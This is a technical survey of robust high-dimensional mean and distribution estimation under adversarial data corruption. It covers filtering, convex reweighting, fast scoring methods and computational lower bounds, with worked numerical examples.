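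Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) worked out the best possible errors in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*. For bounded k-th moments (with k even), no list whose length depends only on α can improve on an error of α^(−1/k), up to constants. For Gaussian data, the limit is √log(1/α) for lists of length polynomial in 1/α. At α = 0.01, these formulas give 10 for bounded variance and 2.1 for Gaussians, and both errors grow without limit as the good data become scarcer. Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau (2020) later reached the optimal error for bounded covariance in *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time*, with an algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data.

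### A few trusted points

Because a list is of limited use to someone who needs one answer, Charikar and colleagues also proposed semi-verified learning, in which the learner has a few carefully checked points. About log m of these trusted points are enough to choose among m candidates. To compare two candidates, the learner can project a trusted point onto the line between them. Along this line, the point is only about σ from the true mean, so if the candidates are far apart, the projection will usually lie nearer the better one.

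In high dimensions, using the untrusted data greatly reduces the number of trusted points needed. With 10,000 coordinates of variance 1, averaging trusted points alone takes about 1,000 of them to reduce the error to 3. With α = 0.1, the untrusted data and a handful of trusted points give the same error, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

The later paper *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a longer list can make the error as small as desired for Gaussian data. To reach error η, the list needs exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/η²)) entries, whatever the dimension. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for fixed α and η, but the list can be very long: for α = 1/4 and η = 0.1, the exponent is about 190 times an unspecified constant. The number of trusted points needed to choose from the list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.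 Ignoring constants, this example needs about 19,000 trusted points, compared with a million for averaging trusted points alone in 10,000 dimensions. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies a related model in which the algorithm can request verification of data instead of starting with a fixed set of trusted points.

### Beyond the mean

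The overlap argument uses the triangle inequality: if two means are both close to a third, they are close to each other. The loss of a regression model does not obey this rule. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, replaced it with two conditions on the clean distribution p, which apply to any loss:

- The best parameters for p have a low loss on every distribution obtained by deleting a small share of p.
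- Any parameters with a low loss on one of these reduced distributions also have a low loss on p itself.

For the mean, the second condition follows from the first. In regression, the second can fail even when the first holds. Suppose an input column is 1 in 1% of the rows and 0 in the rest. If an adversary deletes that 1%, the column's coefficient can't be estimated from the remaining rows. A model with a very wrong coefficient can fit those rows perfectly and still do badly on the full data.

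If two distributions p and q satisfy both conditions and are close in total variation, deleting a little mass from each leaves a common part r. The best parameters for q do well on r by the first condition, and therefore on p by the second. The learner can search for the distribution q that satisfies both conditions and is closest to the observed data, then output the best parameters for q. Since p is within ε of the observed distribution and q is at least as close, p and q are within 2ε of each other.

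This needs an adjustment for finite data, because the total variation distance between a continuous distribution and any finite sample is 1, its maximum. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of a limited set of events. For mean estimation, these are the shares of data on each side of every hyperplane, which the Tukey median also uses.

For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues assume that the fourth moment of the inputs in each direction is at most κ⁴ times the square of the second moment. This limits how much the model can depend on a few rows. For the column in the example, the ratio is 100. If the noise also has a fourth moment of at most σ⁴, the excess squared error is O(σ²κ²ε) when the sample is much larger than d/ε². Under the same assumptions, Klivans and colleagues had obtained an error proportional to √ε in 2018. For means of distributions with identity covariance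 and bounded k-th moments, Zhu and colleagues also reduced the growth of the required sample size with dimension from d^1.5 to about d log d, and existing filtering algorithms can compute the estimate efficiently. In general, however, searching for the closest well-behaved distribution can be as slow as Bob's search for a resilient subset.

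## Finding the mean efficiently: filtering and convex programming

The efficient algorithms of 2016 find the direction in which a dataset varies most. They use it to decide whether the sample mean is reliable and, if it isn't, which points are suspect. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave two of these algorithms in *Robust Estimators*, and Lai and colleagues gave a third. The two in *Robust Estimators* are a filter that removes points in rounds and a slower method that reweights them by convex programming.

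### Outliers that agree on a direction

Suppose that outliers making up a share ε of the data move the mean by δ in some direction v. Each outlier has little weight in the average, so the outliers must lie far out along v, at an average distance of δ/ε from the true mean. The squares of these distances average at least (δ/ε)², so the outliers contribute at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance along v. Diakonikolas and Kane call such a group of outliers a "conspiracy".

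In the 10,000-dimensional example, 1% of the points lie at (1, 1, …, 1) and move the mean by 1.0, so they should add about 1²/0.01 = 100 to the variance along the diagonal. The exact variance there is 99.99, about a hundred times that of clean data, while the variance of each coordinate is 0.9999. In the version where the outliers are scattered around (0.7, …, 0.7), with noise added to each coordinate, the variance along the diagonal is still about 50.

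Outliers do little harm when they lie in many different directions, because they largely cancel out. For example, if an adversary places a million outliers in a sample of 100 million points, each 100 units away in a random direction, together they move the mean by only about 0.001. The learner does not need to distinguish these outliers from inliers, which may be impossible anyway.

The adversary can also divide its outliers equally among k perpendicular directions, still at distance 100. The variance in each direction then rises by 100/k, and the mean moves by 1/√k in total. With 100 directions, the variance rises by 1 in each and the mean moves by 0.1. With 2,500, the variance in each rises by 0.04, which is hard to notice, but the mean moves by only 0.02. The adversary therefore has to give up most of the shift to hide the extra variance.

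### Stability and the certificate lemma

A guarantee also has to account for the inliers that the adversary deletes. The adversary can delete inliers that lie far out along v, which lowers the variance in that direction and offsets the variance that outliers add. Resilience only limits how far deletions can move the mean, while stability also limits how much they can change the variance.

A set S is (ε, δ)-stable around μ if every subset S′ containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of S meets two conditions in every direction v of length 1:

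- The mean of S′, measured along v, is within δ of μ.
- The average of (v·(x − μ))² over the points x in S′ is within δ²/ε of 1.

The first condition is resilience. The second assumes that the clean data have variance of about 1 in every direction. A learner who knows the covariance can ensure this by rescaling the data.

For a very large sample from a standard Gaussian and ε = 0.01, deleting up to 1% of the points moves the mean by at most 0.027, as found earlier. Deleting the furthest 0.5% on each side lowers the variance from 1 to 0.925. Both changes are within the limits for δ = 0.028, so the sample is (0.01, 0.028)-stable. In general, sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance are stable with δ of order ε√log(1/ε), given a sample size of order d/ε².

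If the learner knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, δ is of order √ε and the sample size is d/ε up to logarithmic factors. Here, as with resilience, only most of the sample needs to be stable, and the textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* counts the few extreme points as outliers.

When the original data is stable, the learner can check the corrupted data's covariance, because a small top eigenvalue guarantees that the mean is accurate. Let T be a dataset obtained by corrupting a share ε of a stable set. If the top eigenvalue of T's covariance is at most 1 + λ, then by the certificate lemma the mean of T is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of μ.

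1. Divide T into the surviving inliers, a share 1 − ε, and the outliers, a share ε. Let D be the distance between the means of the two groups and v the direction from one mean to the other.
2. The variance of T along v equals (1 − ε)V₁ + εV₂ + ε(1 − ε)D², where V₁ is the variance of the inliers along v and V₂ that of the outliers.
3. Stability keeps V₁ above 1 − O(δ²/ε), V₂ cannot be negative, and the total is at most 1 + λ. This leaves room for a D of at most O(δ/ε + √(λ/ε)).
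4. The mean of T is εD away from the mean of the surviving inliers, which is itself within δ of μ. The error is therefore at most δ + εD, which is O(δ + √(ελ)).

For Gaussian data with ε = 0.01, if the top eigenvalue is 1.1, step 2 limits D to 4.3, so the sample mean is within about 0.07 of the true mean, regardless of the dimension or what the adversary did. In the example with outliers at (1, 1, …, 1), λ is about 99 and √(ελ) is about 1.0, which matches the actual error.

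### The filter

If the top eigenvalue is too large, the lemma gives only a weak guarantee, but the outliers stand out in the direction of the top eigenvector. The filter uses this direction as follows.

1. Discard points that are absurdly far from most of the others, such as those more than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance of the remaining points.
3. Find the top eigenvalue of the covariance and the direction v that belongs to it.
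4. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold slightly above 1, output the mean and stop.
5. Otherwise, project every point onto v and take its squared distance from the mean. The ε share of points with the largest squared distances keep these values as their scores, and all other points score 0.
6. Remove each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score.
7. Return to step 2 with the points that are left.

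Each round removes at least the point with the highest score, so the filter always finishes.

In the 10,000-dimensional example, with a sample large enough to ignore sampling error, v is the diagonal. Along it, the corrupted mean lies at 1, the outliers at 100, and nearly all inliers between −6 and 6. Each outlier's squared distance from the corrupted mean is about 9,800, while no inlier's is likely to exceed 50, so the 1% of points with non-zero scores are exactly the outliers. They all share the highest score, so the first round removes them all. In the second round, the top eigenvalue is close to 1, and the filter outputs a mean with almost no error.

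If the adversary instead puts its outliers at distance 2 from the true mean, the variance in their direction is only about 1.03. This passes the test in step 4, so the filter keeps all the outliers. But they move the mean by 0.02, which is close to the error of 0.0127 that no estimator can rule out.

The threshold determines how much an adversary can get past the filter. The analysis in *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* sets it at 1 + 8δ²/ε, or about 1.6 for Gaussian data with ε = 0.01. Outliers at distance 7 give a variance of 1.48, so they would also survive, and they move the mean by 0.07. This shift is still independent of the dimension, but it is more than five times the lower bound.

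An adversary can try to mislead the filter with decoys. Suppose it places 0.1% of all points at distance 100 along the first axis, half on each side, and another 0.9% at a single spot 30 units along the second axis. The decoys add 10 to the variance along the first axis without moving the mean. The other outliers add about 8 along the second axis and move the mean by 0.27. The top eigenvector therefore points along the first axis. The filter removes the decoys first and finds the second axis in a later round.

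### Why it removes more outliers than inliers

The filter inevitably removes some inliers, since a genuine point may also lie far out along v. It must therefore remove outliers at least as fast as inliers.

Suppose 1% of the points are outliers at distance 10 from the mean of standard Gaussian data. Each outlier has a squared distance of about 98, while inliers average about 1. But there are 99 times as many inliers, so the two groups have nearly the same total. If every point kept its squared distance as its score, about half of the removed points would be inliers, and if the outliers were closer to the mean, most would be. This is why step 5 sets all but the largest ε share of the scores to 0. The squared distances of the furthest 1% of inliers add up to only about 0.085n, where n is the number of points. The outliers account for nearly all of the excess variance, a total of about λn. Whenever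 λ is above the threshold of 0.6, the outliers therefore have well over half of the total score, and each round is expected to remove more outliers than inliers.

In some rounds, the filter may by chance remove more inliers than outliers. To bound this risk, the proof tracks the number of outliers still present plus the number of inliers already removed. This count starts at no more than εn, never falls below 0, and never rises in expectation. A gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow, and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching £3. By the same reasoning, the count stays below 3εn throughout with probability at least 2/3. In that case, the filter ends with a set that contains nearly all the inliers and few outliers, and whose covariance has a small top eigenvalue, so the certificate lemma applies.

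Step 6 fixes only the probability of removing each point, so the learner can carry it out in several ways. It can draw one random cut-off and remove every point that scores above it. Diakonikolas and Kane report that this usually finishes in a few rounds on real data. Removing points independently reduces the chance of failure from 1/3 to a probability exponentially small in εn. The learner can also reduce each point's weight in proportion to its score, which involves no randomness but may take up to εn rounds.

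The original filter for Gaussian data in *Robust Estimators* was deterministic. Diakonikolas and colleagues look for a distance t along v beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian would produce, and remove everything beyond it. Ignoring small corrections for finite samples, at most a share 2exp(−t²/2) of the inliers lies that far out, and the filter acts only if the share of all points there is at least 8exp(−t²/2). At t = 4, this threshold is 0.27%, so a cluster of 1% of the points at distance 10 triggers the filter. A suitable t must exist whenever the variance is too large, because tails that were thin at every distance could not produce that much variance.

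This version requires inliers with known tails. When the learner knows only a bound on the variance, such a t may not exist, so the algorithm uses the random removal in step 6 instead. The threshold must also be higher, since uncorrupted data could have a variance of 2 in some direction. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas and colleagues set the threshold at 9 for data with variance at most 1 and reach the best possible error, O(√ε), with about (d/ε) log d samples.

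### Reweighting by convex programming

The second algorithm in *Robust Estimators* assigns a weight to each of the n points instead of permanently discarding any. The weights sum to 1, and the algorithm outputs the weighted mean. No weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), slightly more than an equal share. Without this limit, the learner could put all the weight on one point and get a variance of 0.

Any permitted weighting whose variance is at most about 1 in every direction has a mean close to μ, by a version of the certificate lemma for weighted data. One such weighting is w*, which divides the weight equally among the surviving inliers. The learner does not know which points these are, but it can search for any weighting that meets the same variance condition.

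Efficient search methods exist for convex sets, which contain every average of two of their members. The set of permitted weightings is convex, but the set of those with low variance is not. If two weightings have low variance around means that are far apart, their average will have high variance. If the learner knew μ, it could measure squared distances from μ instead and the problem would be convex, which is why Diakonikolas and Kane call the method "unknown convex programming".

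The way round this is a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a weighting w and either accepts it or finds a flat boundary with w on one side and w* on the other. It works like this:

1. Compute the weighted mean m of w and the direction v in which the weighted variance is largest.
2. If this variance is low enough, accept w.
3. Otherwise, define L(u) for any weighting u as the average of (v·(x − m))² under the weights u. The point m stays fixed, so L is a linear function of u.
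4. L(w) is the excessive variance, 1 + λ. L(w*) is at most 1 + O(δ²/ε + ελ), which is smaller. Every weighting u with L(u) ≥ L(w) can therefore be ruled out without losing w*.

In the 10,000-dimensional example, L(w) is about 100 when w gives every point equal weight. The weights w* include only the inliers, which have a variance of 1 around a mean that lies 1.0 away from m, so L(w*) is about 2. The oracle therefore separates w from w* without needing any information about which points are inliers.

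The ellipsoid algorithm, a classical method of convex optimisation, uses these boundaries to narrow the search. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains w* and tests the weighting at the centre. If the oracle rejects that weighting, the algorithm cuts away the part of the ellipsoid that the oracle has ruled out and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. The oracle must accept a weighting within a polynomial number of cuts.

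Both methods reach an error of O(δ) for any stable set if ε is below a small constant, but they require very different amounts of computation. In each round, the filter computes little more than a top eigenvector, which takes a modest number of passes through the data. The ellipsoid algorithm works in a space with one dimension per data point, so for 100 million points, storing a single ellipsoid takes a matrix with 10¹⁶ entries.

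In 2016 the slower method had two advantages over the filter. It required only stability, while the filter also needed tail bounds, and it was proven to work with fewer samples. The filter has since matched it on both, and the version with random removal works under stability alone. The first analysis of the filter required the inliers to obey strict tail bounds at every distance, which took many samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is enough for fewer than about ε/t² of the inliers to lie beyond distance t, because if the variance is too high, the outliers beyond some distance t must exceed that share. A much smaller sample meets this weaker condition.

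### From the mean to whole distributions

For a Gaussian with known covariance, the theorem in *Robust Estimators* gives an error of O(ε√log(1/ε)) in the mean with a sample of order d/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. In the other theorems, the algorithm outputs a whole distribution of the same type as the clean one, and the error is the total variation distance between the two.

| Clean distribution | Sample size, up to logarithmic factors | Error in total variation |
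|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, unknown mean and covariance | d²/ε² | O(ε log^1.5(1/ε)) |
| Binary product distribution | d⁶/ε³ | O(√(ε log(1/ε))) |
| Mixture of two balanced binary products | d⁴/ε^(13/6) | O(ε^(1/6)) |
| Mixture of k spherical Gaussians, k constant | polynomial in d and 1/ε | about √ε |

A binary product distribution generates independent yes-or-no values, each with its own probability of "yes". It is balanced if none of these probabilities is close to 0 or 1, and the error then improves to O(ε√log(1/ε)). A mixture picks one of several distributions at random and draws a point from it. A spherical Gaussian has the same variance in every direction.

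None of these errors depends on d, but their sizes differ. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the formulas give 0.10 for the Gaussian and 0.46 for the mixture of two products. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the second bound is of little use unless the corruption is much rarer than 1%. The sample sizes also vary. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.01, the Gaussian result requires about 10¹² points and the one for product distributions about 10³⁰. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that they did not try to reduce the larger number, and that their methods for Gaussians could bring it close to the optimum.

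A covariance is an average of products of coordinates, so it can be estimated in much the same way as a mean. If a group of outliers distorts the covariance, some quadratic function of the data, p(x) = xᵀAx − c, must take unusual values on them, and these again produce excess variance, this time in p. The algorithm finds the quadratic function with the largest variance by computing the top eigenvector of a d² × d² matrix, then removes points where p is extreme. To detect an excess, it must compare the variance of p with the variance expected without outliers. For a Gaussian, the covariance determines the variance of every quadratic function, so the algorithm can compute the expected value from its current estimate. This is not true of distributions in general, so the result relies much more heavily on the Gaussian assumption than the result for the mean does.

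When both the mean and the covariance are unknown, the algorithm first pairs the samples and takes the difference within each pair. The differences have mean 0 whatever the original mean was, but the share of corrupted points can double. The algorithm estimates the covariance from these differences, rescales the original data to have variance close to 1 in every direction, and then estimates the mean as before.

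The algorithms take ε as an input, but the learner does not need to know it exactly. It can run the algorithm with a series of guesses for ε and then hold a tournament among the resulting distributions. To compare two candidates P and Q, the learner looks at the region where P has the higher density and rejects Q if far more of the test data fall there than Q predicts. With enough data, the winner's error is within a constant factor of the error from the right guess.

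### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues handled decoys differently. The single direction of largest variance may be unrelated to the shift in the mean, so their algorithm instead divides the space into two halves, one spanned by the directions of largest variance and the other by those of smallest variance.

The ordinary sample mean is already accurate in the low-variance half. In the 10,000-dimensional example, suppose an initial pruning has removed all points more than about 100 from the centre. The outliers can then add at most 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the variance, summed over all perpendicular directions. If any of the 5,000 lowest-variance directions had excess variance above 0.02, all 5,000 directions in the other half would have at least as much, and the sum would exceed 100. The excess in the low-variance half is therefore at most 0.02, so by the reasoning behind the certificate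 lemma, the outliers cannot have moved the mean far in any direction there.

The algorithm keeps the sample mean for that half, projects all points onto the other half, and repeats the procedure there. With 10,000 coordinates, about 13 halvings reduce the problem to a single dimension, where the algorithm takes the median. Each stage contributes an error of order ε, and the squared errors add because the stages cover perpendicular directions. For a spherical Gaussian with variance σ², the total error is O(εσ√log d), using about d/ε² samples up to logarithmic factors.

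The error still depends on the dimension through the factor √log d, but this factor grows very slowly, from about 3.0 for 10,000 coordinates to 3.7 for a million. The geometric median's error has a factor of √d, which is 100 and 1,000 at those dimensions.

The two groups' results differ more when the covariance is unknown. Lai and colleagues estimate the mean of a general Gaussian with an error proportional to √(ε log d), while the error in *Robust Estimators* is proportional to ε up to factors of log(1/ε). Lai and colleagues' error bound for the covariance scales with the largest variance in any direction. If the data have a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an error of 1 is only 1% of the first variance but 100 times the second. Diakonikolas and colleagues measure the error relative to the variance in each direction, as closeness in total variation requires.

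By contrast, Lai and colleagues assumed much less about the clean data. For any distribution with bounded fourth moments and the same variance in all directions, their algorithm has an error of order ε^(3/4)√log d, which is optimal except for the √log d factor. Later work on stability removed that factor. According to the survey by Diakonikolas and Kane, an efficient algorithm achieves an error of order ε^(1−1/k) in any dimension when the clean data has identity covariance and bounded k-th moments. Lai and colleagues' published code took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points with 500 coordinates.

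### Experiments

The theorems do not specify the constants, which turned out to matter in practice. When Diakonikolas and colleagues implemented the filter from *Robust Estimators* as written, it failed to remove any outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too cautious. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, they made two changes. They measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, which the outliers may have shifted. They also repeatedly adjusted the cut-off until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected number of outliers.

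The first experiment used Gaussian data with identity covariance in 100 to 400 dimensions, with every coordinate of the true mean equal to 1. There were 10d/ε² points with ε = 0.1, or 400,000 points in 400 dimensions. Half of the outliers had random coordinates of 0 or 1. The other half were 0 in nearly every coordinate, with a first coordinate of 0 or 12 and a second of −2 or 0. Few of these outliers are unusually far from the true mean, but they deviate from it in a similar direction, so they shift the plain mean by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400.

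The benchmark was the mean of the inliers alone, which a learner could compute only if it knew which points were outliers. Four methods did increasingly worse than this benchmark as the dimension rose: the plain mean, pruning by distance, the geometric median, and RANSAC, which computes estimates from many random subsets and keeps the one that fits best. The algorithm of Lai and colleagues had a much smaller error, and the filter did better still, almost matching the benchmark.

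A second experiment tested covariance estimation with ε = 0.05 in 10 to 100 dimensions, with up to 20,000 points. Memory limits prevented larger tests, because the algorithms work with fourth moments. In one version, all outliers lay exactly at zero, the centre of the data. Pruning cannot remove these outliers, because they are closer to the centre than any inlier, but they make the data look less spread out. In another version, the clean data were stretched along one axis and the outliers along a different one. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error exceeded the benchmark by about 0.0001 in both versions, while the error of Lai and colleagues' algorithm exceeded it by between 0.1 and 2.

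These errors are far smaller than the theory's lower bounds, which is possible because the outliers were not the worst possible. The experimenters tried various noise distributions and looked for ones that the tested methods handled poorly, but they fixed the noise in advance. The experiments did not include an adversary that knew the filter's threshold, which could place its outliers just below that threshold, as in the example with distance 2.

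The third experiment used real genetic data. In 2008 John Novembre and colleagues analysed the genomes of 1,387 Europeans and plotted each person along the two directions in which the genetic data vary most. The plot resembled a map of Europe, with people from neighbouring countries next to each other. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a version of these data with 20 coordinates, rotated it at random, and added artificial outliers. The outliers distorted the two main directions so much that the plot no longer resembled a map, and pruning did not fix this. After filtering, the map was largely recognisable again. Of the other methods they tried, including several versions of robust principal component analysis, only that of Lai and colleagues produced a meaningful map, which was somewhat more skewed than the one from filtering. They compared the maps by eye, since no correct answer exists for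 these data.

The filter also removed some real people's data, mostly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat such a small group as outliers in a mainly Western European sample. When a small group lies far from the rest, nothing in the data shows whether it is genuine or planted by an adversary, and the filter treats both cases alike.

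## Speed, computational limits and the power of the adversary

The filter and the convex program run in polynomial time, and their error is within a modest factor of the best possible for Gaussian data. Later algorithms run in almost the minimum possible time. Improving the accuracy has proved harder, and several results suggest that no efficient algorithm can match the accuracy achievable with unlimited computation.

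### Scoring many directions at once

Reading n points with d coordinates takes about nd steps, or 10¹² for 100 million points in 10,000 dimensions. The ellipsoid algorithm is far slower. One round of the filter takes only a modest multiple of nd steps, but an adversary can force many rounds. In the earlier example, outliers make up 1% of the data and are divided among 100 perpendicular directions, at distance 100. The variance in each of these directions is 2, and the filter needs about 100 rounds to deal with the directions one at a time. In the worst case it needs on the order of d rounds, for a total of about nd² steps, or 10¹⁶ for the same 100 million points.

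In 2019 Yu Cheng, Ilias Diakonikolas and Rong Ge used fast solvers for convex programs to reach a running time of about nd/ε⁶. This is an improvement when ε is large, but at ε = 0.01 the factor 1/ε⁶ is 10¹². Later that year Yihe Dong, Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li removed this factor in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, with an algorithm that takes nd steps, up to logarithmic factors.

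It scores each point by a weighted sum of its squared distances from the mean along many directions. A direction in which the data have variance λ gets a weight proportional to e^(αλ), and the weights sum to 1. At α = 0 all directions count equally, so the score depends only on distance from the mean, and in the example outliers and inliers both score about 1. When α is very large, only the direction of highest variance counts, as in the filter. At α = 10, the 100 corrupted directions together get 99.6% of the weight. Every outlier then scores about 100, while inliers score about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a single round identifies all the outliers.

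One set of weights may still miss directions with a smaller excess. The algorithm therefore updates the weights by a method called matrix multiplicative weights:

1. Start with equal weight on every direction.
2. Score the points and reduce the influence of those with high scores, until the weighted average of the variances is close to its value for clean data.
3. Add the resulting covariance matrix to a running total, and compute new direction weights from the exponential of that total.
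4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about log d times.

A general theorem about such updates guarantees that, averaged over the rounds, the weighted variance is nearly as large as the variance in any single direction. Step 2 keeps the weighted variance low, so no direction has a high average variance. Downweighting points never increases their total squared spread in any direction, so the final variance in each direction is no higher than its average over the rounds. Each run of the procedure cuts the excess in the top eigenvalue by a constant factor, and about log d runs are enough.

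The algorithm never computes the covariance matrix, because that alone would take nd² steps. It only multiplies the matrix by vectors, which takes one pass through the data each time, and estimates all the scores from a small number of random vectors.

An estimator's practical value also depends on how much corruption it tolerates and whether it needs to know ε. Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*, refine the dimension-halving method of Lai and colleagues. Their version takes about d³ + nd² steps, but it does not need to know ε, and its breakdown point is 50%, the highest possible, compared with 28% for an earlier reweighting method. Their error bound has an extra factor of √log d, which Bateni and colleagues believe comes from their proof and not from the algorithm.

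### Hiding a shift from the covariance

For Gaussian data with identity covariance under strong contamination, efficient algorithms reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε), while unlimited computation allows order ε. The ratio of the two formulas is only 2.1 at ε = 0.01 and 3.7 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

The gap exists because an adversary that can delete points can shift the mean without changing the covariance. Suppose it replaces the 1% of points furthest along a direction v with outliers 2.74 units from the true mean on the opposite side. Deleting the points lowers the variance along v, and the outliers raise it back to 1. The mean moves by 0.054, but the top eigenvalue of the covariance doesn't change. The median along v moves by only 0.025, so a learner who knew v could estimate the mean more accurately.

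The third moment along v does change, from 0 to −0.24. To look for such a change in every direction, an algorithm has to work with a table of d³ third moments, which has 10¹² entries when d is 10,000. An adversary that accepts a smaller shift can also match the third moment, then the fourth, and so on.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, turned this idea into a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which never see individual data points. Such an algorithm chooses a bounded function and receives its average over the corrupted distribution, accurate to within a tolerance τ. The function might, for instance, equal 1 when the first coordinate exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. Answering one query from real data takes about 1/τ² samples. The filter fits this model because it relies on means, covariances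 and shares of points, which are all averages. Most other methods in statistics and machine learning fit it too. The best-known exception is Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of equations exactly.

In the hard cases, the data look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except a hidden direction v, where they follow a corrupted distribution whose first m moments match the Gaussian's. Queries about those moments therefore don't help the algorithm find v. Guessing v at random fails too, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to v, and the data look almost exactly Gaussian along it. Since a high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, the algorithm has to make exponentially many queries or ask for very precise answers.

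For an error of order ε, the required precision corresponds to a running time of at least d^(c·log^(1/4)(1/ε)) for some constant c. The exponent grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no statistical-query algorithm can reach this error in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The same is true of any error that improves on ε√log(1/ε) by a fixed power of the logarithm. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches order ε in time d^O(√log(1/ε)) by filtering on higher moments. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. The lower bound therefore restricts how running time grows as ε shrinks, but still allows an accurate polynomial-time algorithm at a fixed corruption level such as 1%.

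The bound does not apply to Huber contamination, for which a polynomial-time algorithm with error O(ε) exists. An adversary that can only add points cannot lower the variance. To keep the variance along v at 1, it must place its outliers within about 1 unit of the mean, which moves the mean by only about ε. The power to delete points therefore makes the problem computationally harder, although it changes the best possible error only by a constant factor.

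Other problems have larger gaps that do persist under Huber contamination. Suppose that only k of the d coordinates of a Gaussian's mean are non-zero. Without corruption, about k log d samples are enough to estimate the mean to a fixed accuracy. With corruption, that many are still enough if computation is unlimited, but Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that efficient statistical-query algorithms need nearly k² samples. For k = 100, that is roughly 10,000 samples instead of 100, before logarithmic factors.

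Corruption can also raise the number of samples that every algorithm needs, even with unlimited running time. Testing whether the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian is zero or at least a fixed distance from zero takes on the order of √d clean samples. If an adversary controls a fraction of the samples equal to 1/100 of that distance, the test takes on the order of d samples, the same order as estimating the mean requires.

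### Certifying higher moments with sums of squares

The gap is wider when the learner knows only that the clean data have a bounded k-th moment in every direction. The best possible error is of order ε^(1−1/k), while the filter's error is of order √ε. For k = 4 and ε = 0.0001, these are 0.001 and 0.01. Efficient algorithms achieve the smaller order of error if the covariance is known, but here the learner has only an upper bound on it.

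This matters because when the true variance is below the limit, outliers can shift the mean without pushing the variance over the limit. Suppose the clean data have variance 0.5 along v and the limit is 1. If 1% of the points are outliers at distance 7, the variance rises only to 0.98 and passes the check, but the mean moves by 0.07. The fourth moment would reveal the outliers, because they raise it by about 24, while clean Gaussian data with variance 0.5 have a fourth moment of 0.75.

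A learner would therefore like to check that the fourth moment is small in every direction. The top eigenvector answers the corresponding question for the variance, but no similar shortcut exists for the fourth moment in general. In some cases a short algebraic proof can replace the search. Suppose each coordinate of the data is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The fourth moment along a direction v of length ‖v‖ satisfies

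3‖v‖⁴ − E[(v·x)⁴] = 2(v₁²)² + 2(v₂²)² + … + 2(v_d²)².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction of length 1. Computers can search for such identities by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Distributions with such an identity have "certifiably bounded moments". They include distributions with independent, well-behaved coordinates and strongly log-concave distributions.

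Hopkins and Li (2017), in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs*, and, independently, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer built estimators on this idea. In effect, the learner searches for a large subset of the data whose moments have such a certificate. If the clean data have certifiably bounded k-th moments, the error is of order ε^(1−1/k), which is the best possible. Ignoring constants, raising k from 2 to 8 reduces the error at ε = 0.01 from 0.1 to 0.018. The sample size and running time are polynomial for fixed k, but their exponents grow with k. In 10,000 dimensions, the table of fourth moments alone has 10¹⁶ entries.

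In 2025 Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel proved that every sub-Gaussian distribution has certificates of this kind. Sum-of-squares methods therefore work for all sub-Gaussian data, even when the covariance is unknown.

### Small sets in graphs

Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, give evidence that efficient algorithms may be unable to achieve error below √ε for distributions with only a fixed number of bounded moments. They could not use statistical query bounds as evidence, because a simple algorithm finds the mean to the best possible accuracy with polynomially many queries. That algorithm needs exponential time to process the answers, but the query model does not count this time.

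They relied instead on a conjecture about graphs called the small-set expansion hypothesis. The expansion of a set of vertices is the probability that a random step from a random member leaves the set. In a social network, a group whose members have 95% of their friendships within the group has expansion 0.05. According to the hypothesis, when δ is small enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some set containing a share δ of the vertices has expansion close to 0 from graphs in which every set of that size has expansion close to 1.

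The graph problem is connected to outliers because the graph's eigenvectors can be used to turn each vertex into a point in space. A small set with low expansion becomes a small group of points that lie far out in a common direction. An algorithm that could rule out such groups in data could therefore solve the graph problem.

Boaz Barak and colleagues had already shown that, under the hypothesis, no efficient algorithm can approximate the largest fourth moment to within a constant factor. Hopkins and Li proved that the problem stays hard even when the task is only to distinguish a dataset with a large fourth moment from one whose first 100 moments all behave like a Gaussian's. This does not conflict with the 2025 result, because a sub-Gaussian distribution must have Gaussian-like bounds on all its moments, not just the first 100. Hopkins and Li also proved that even approximately checking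 resilience is hard.

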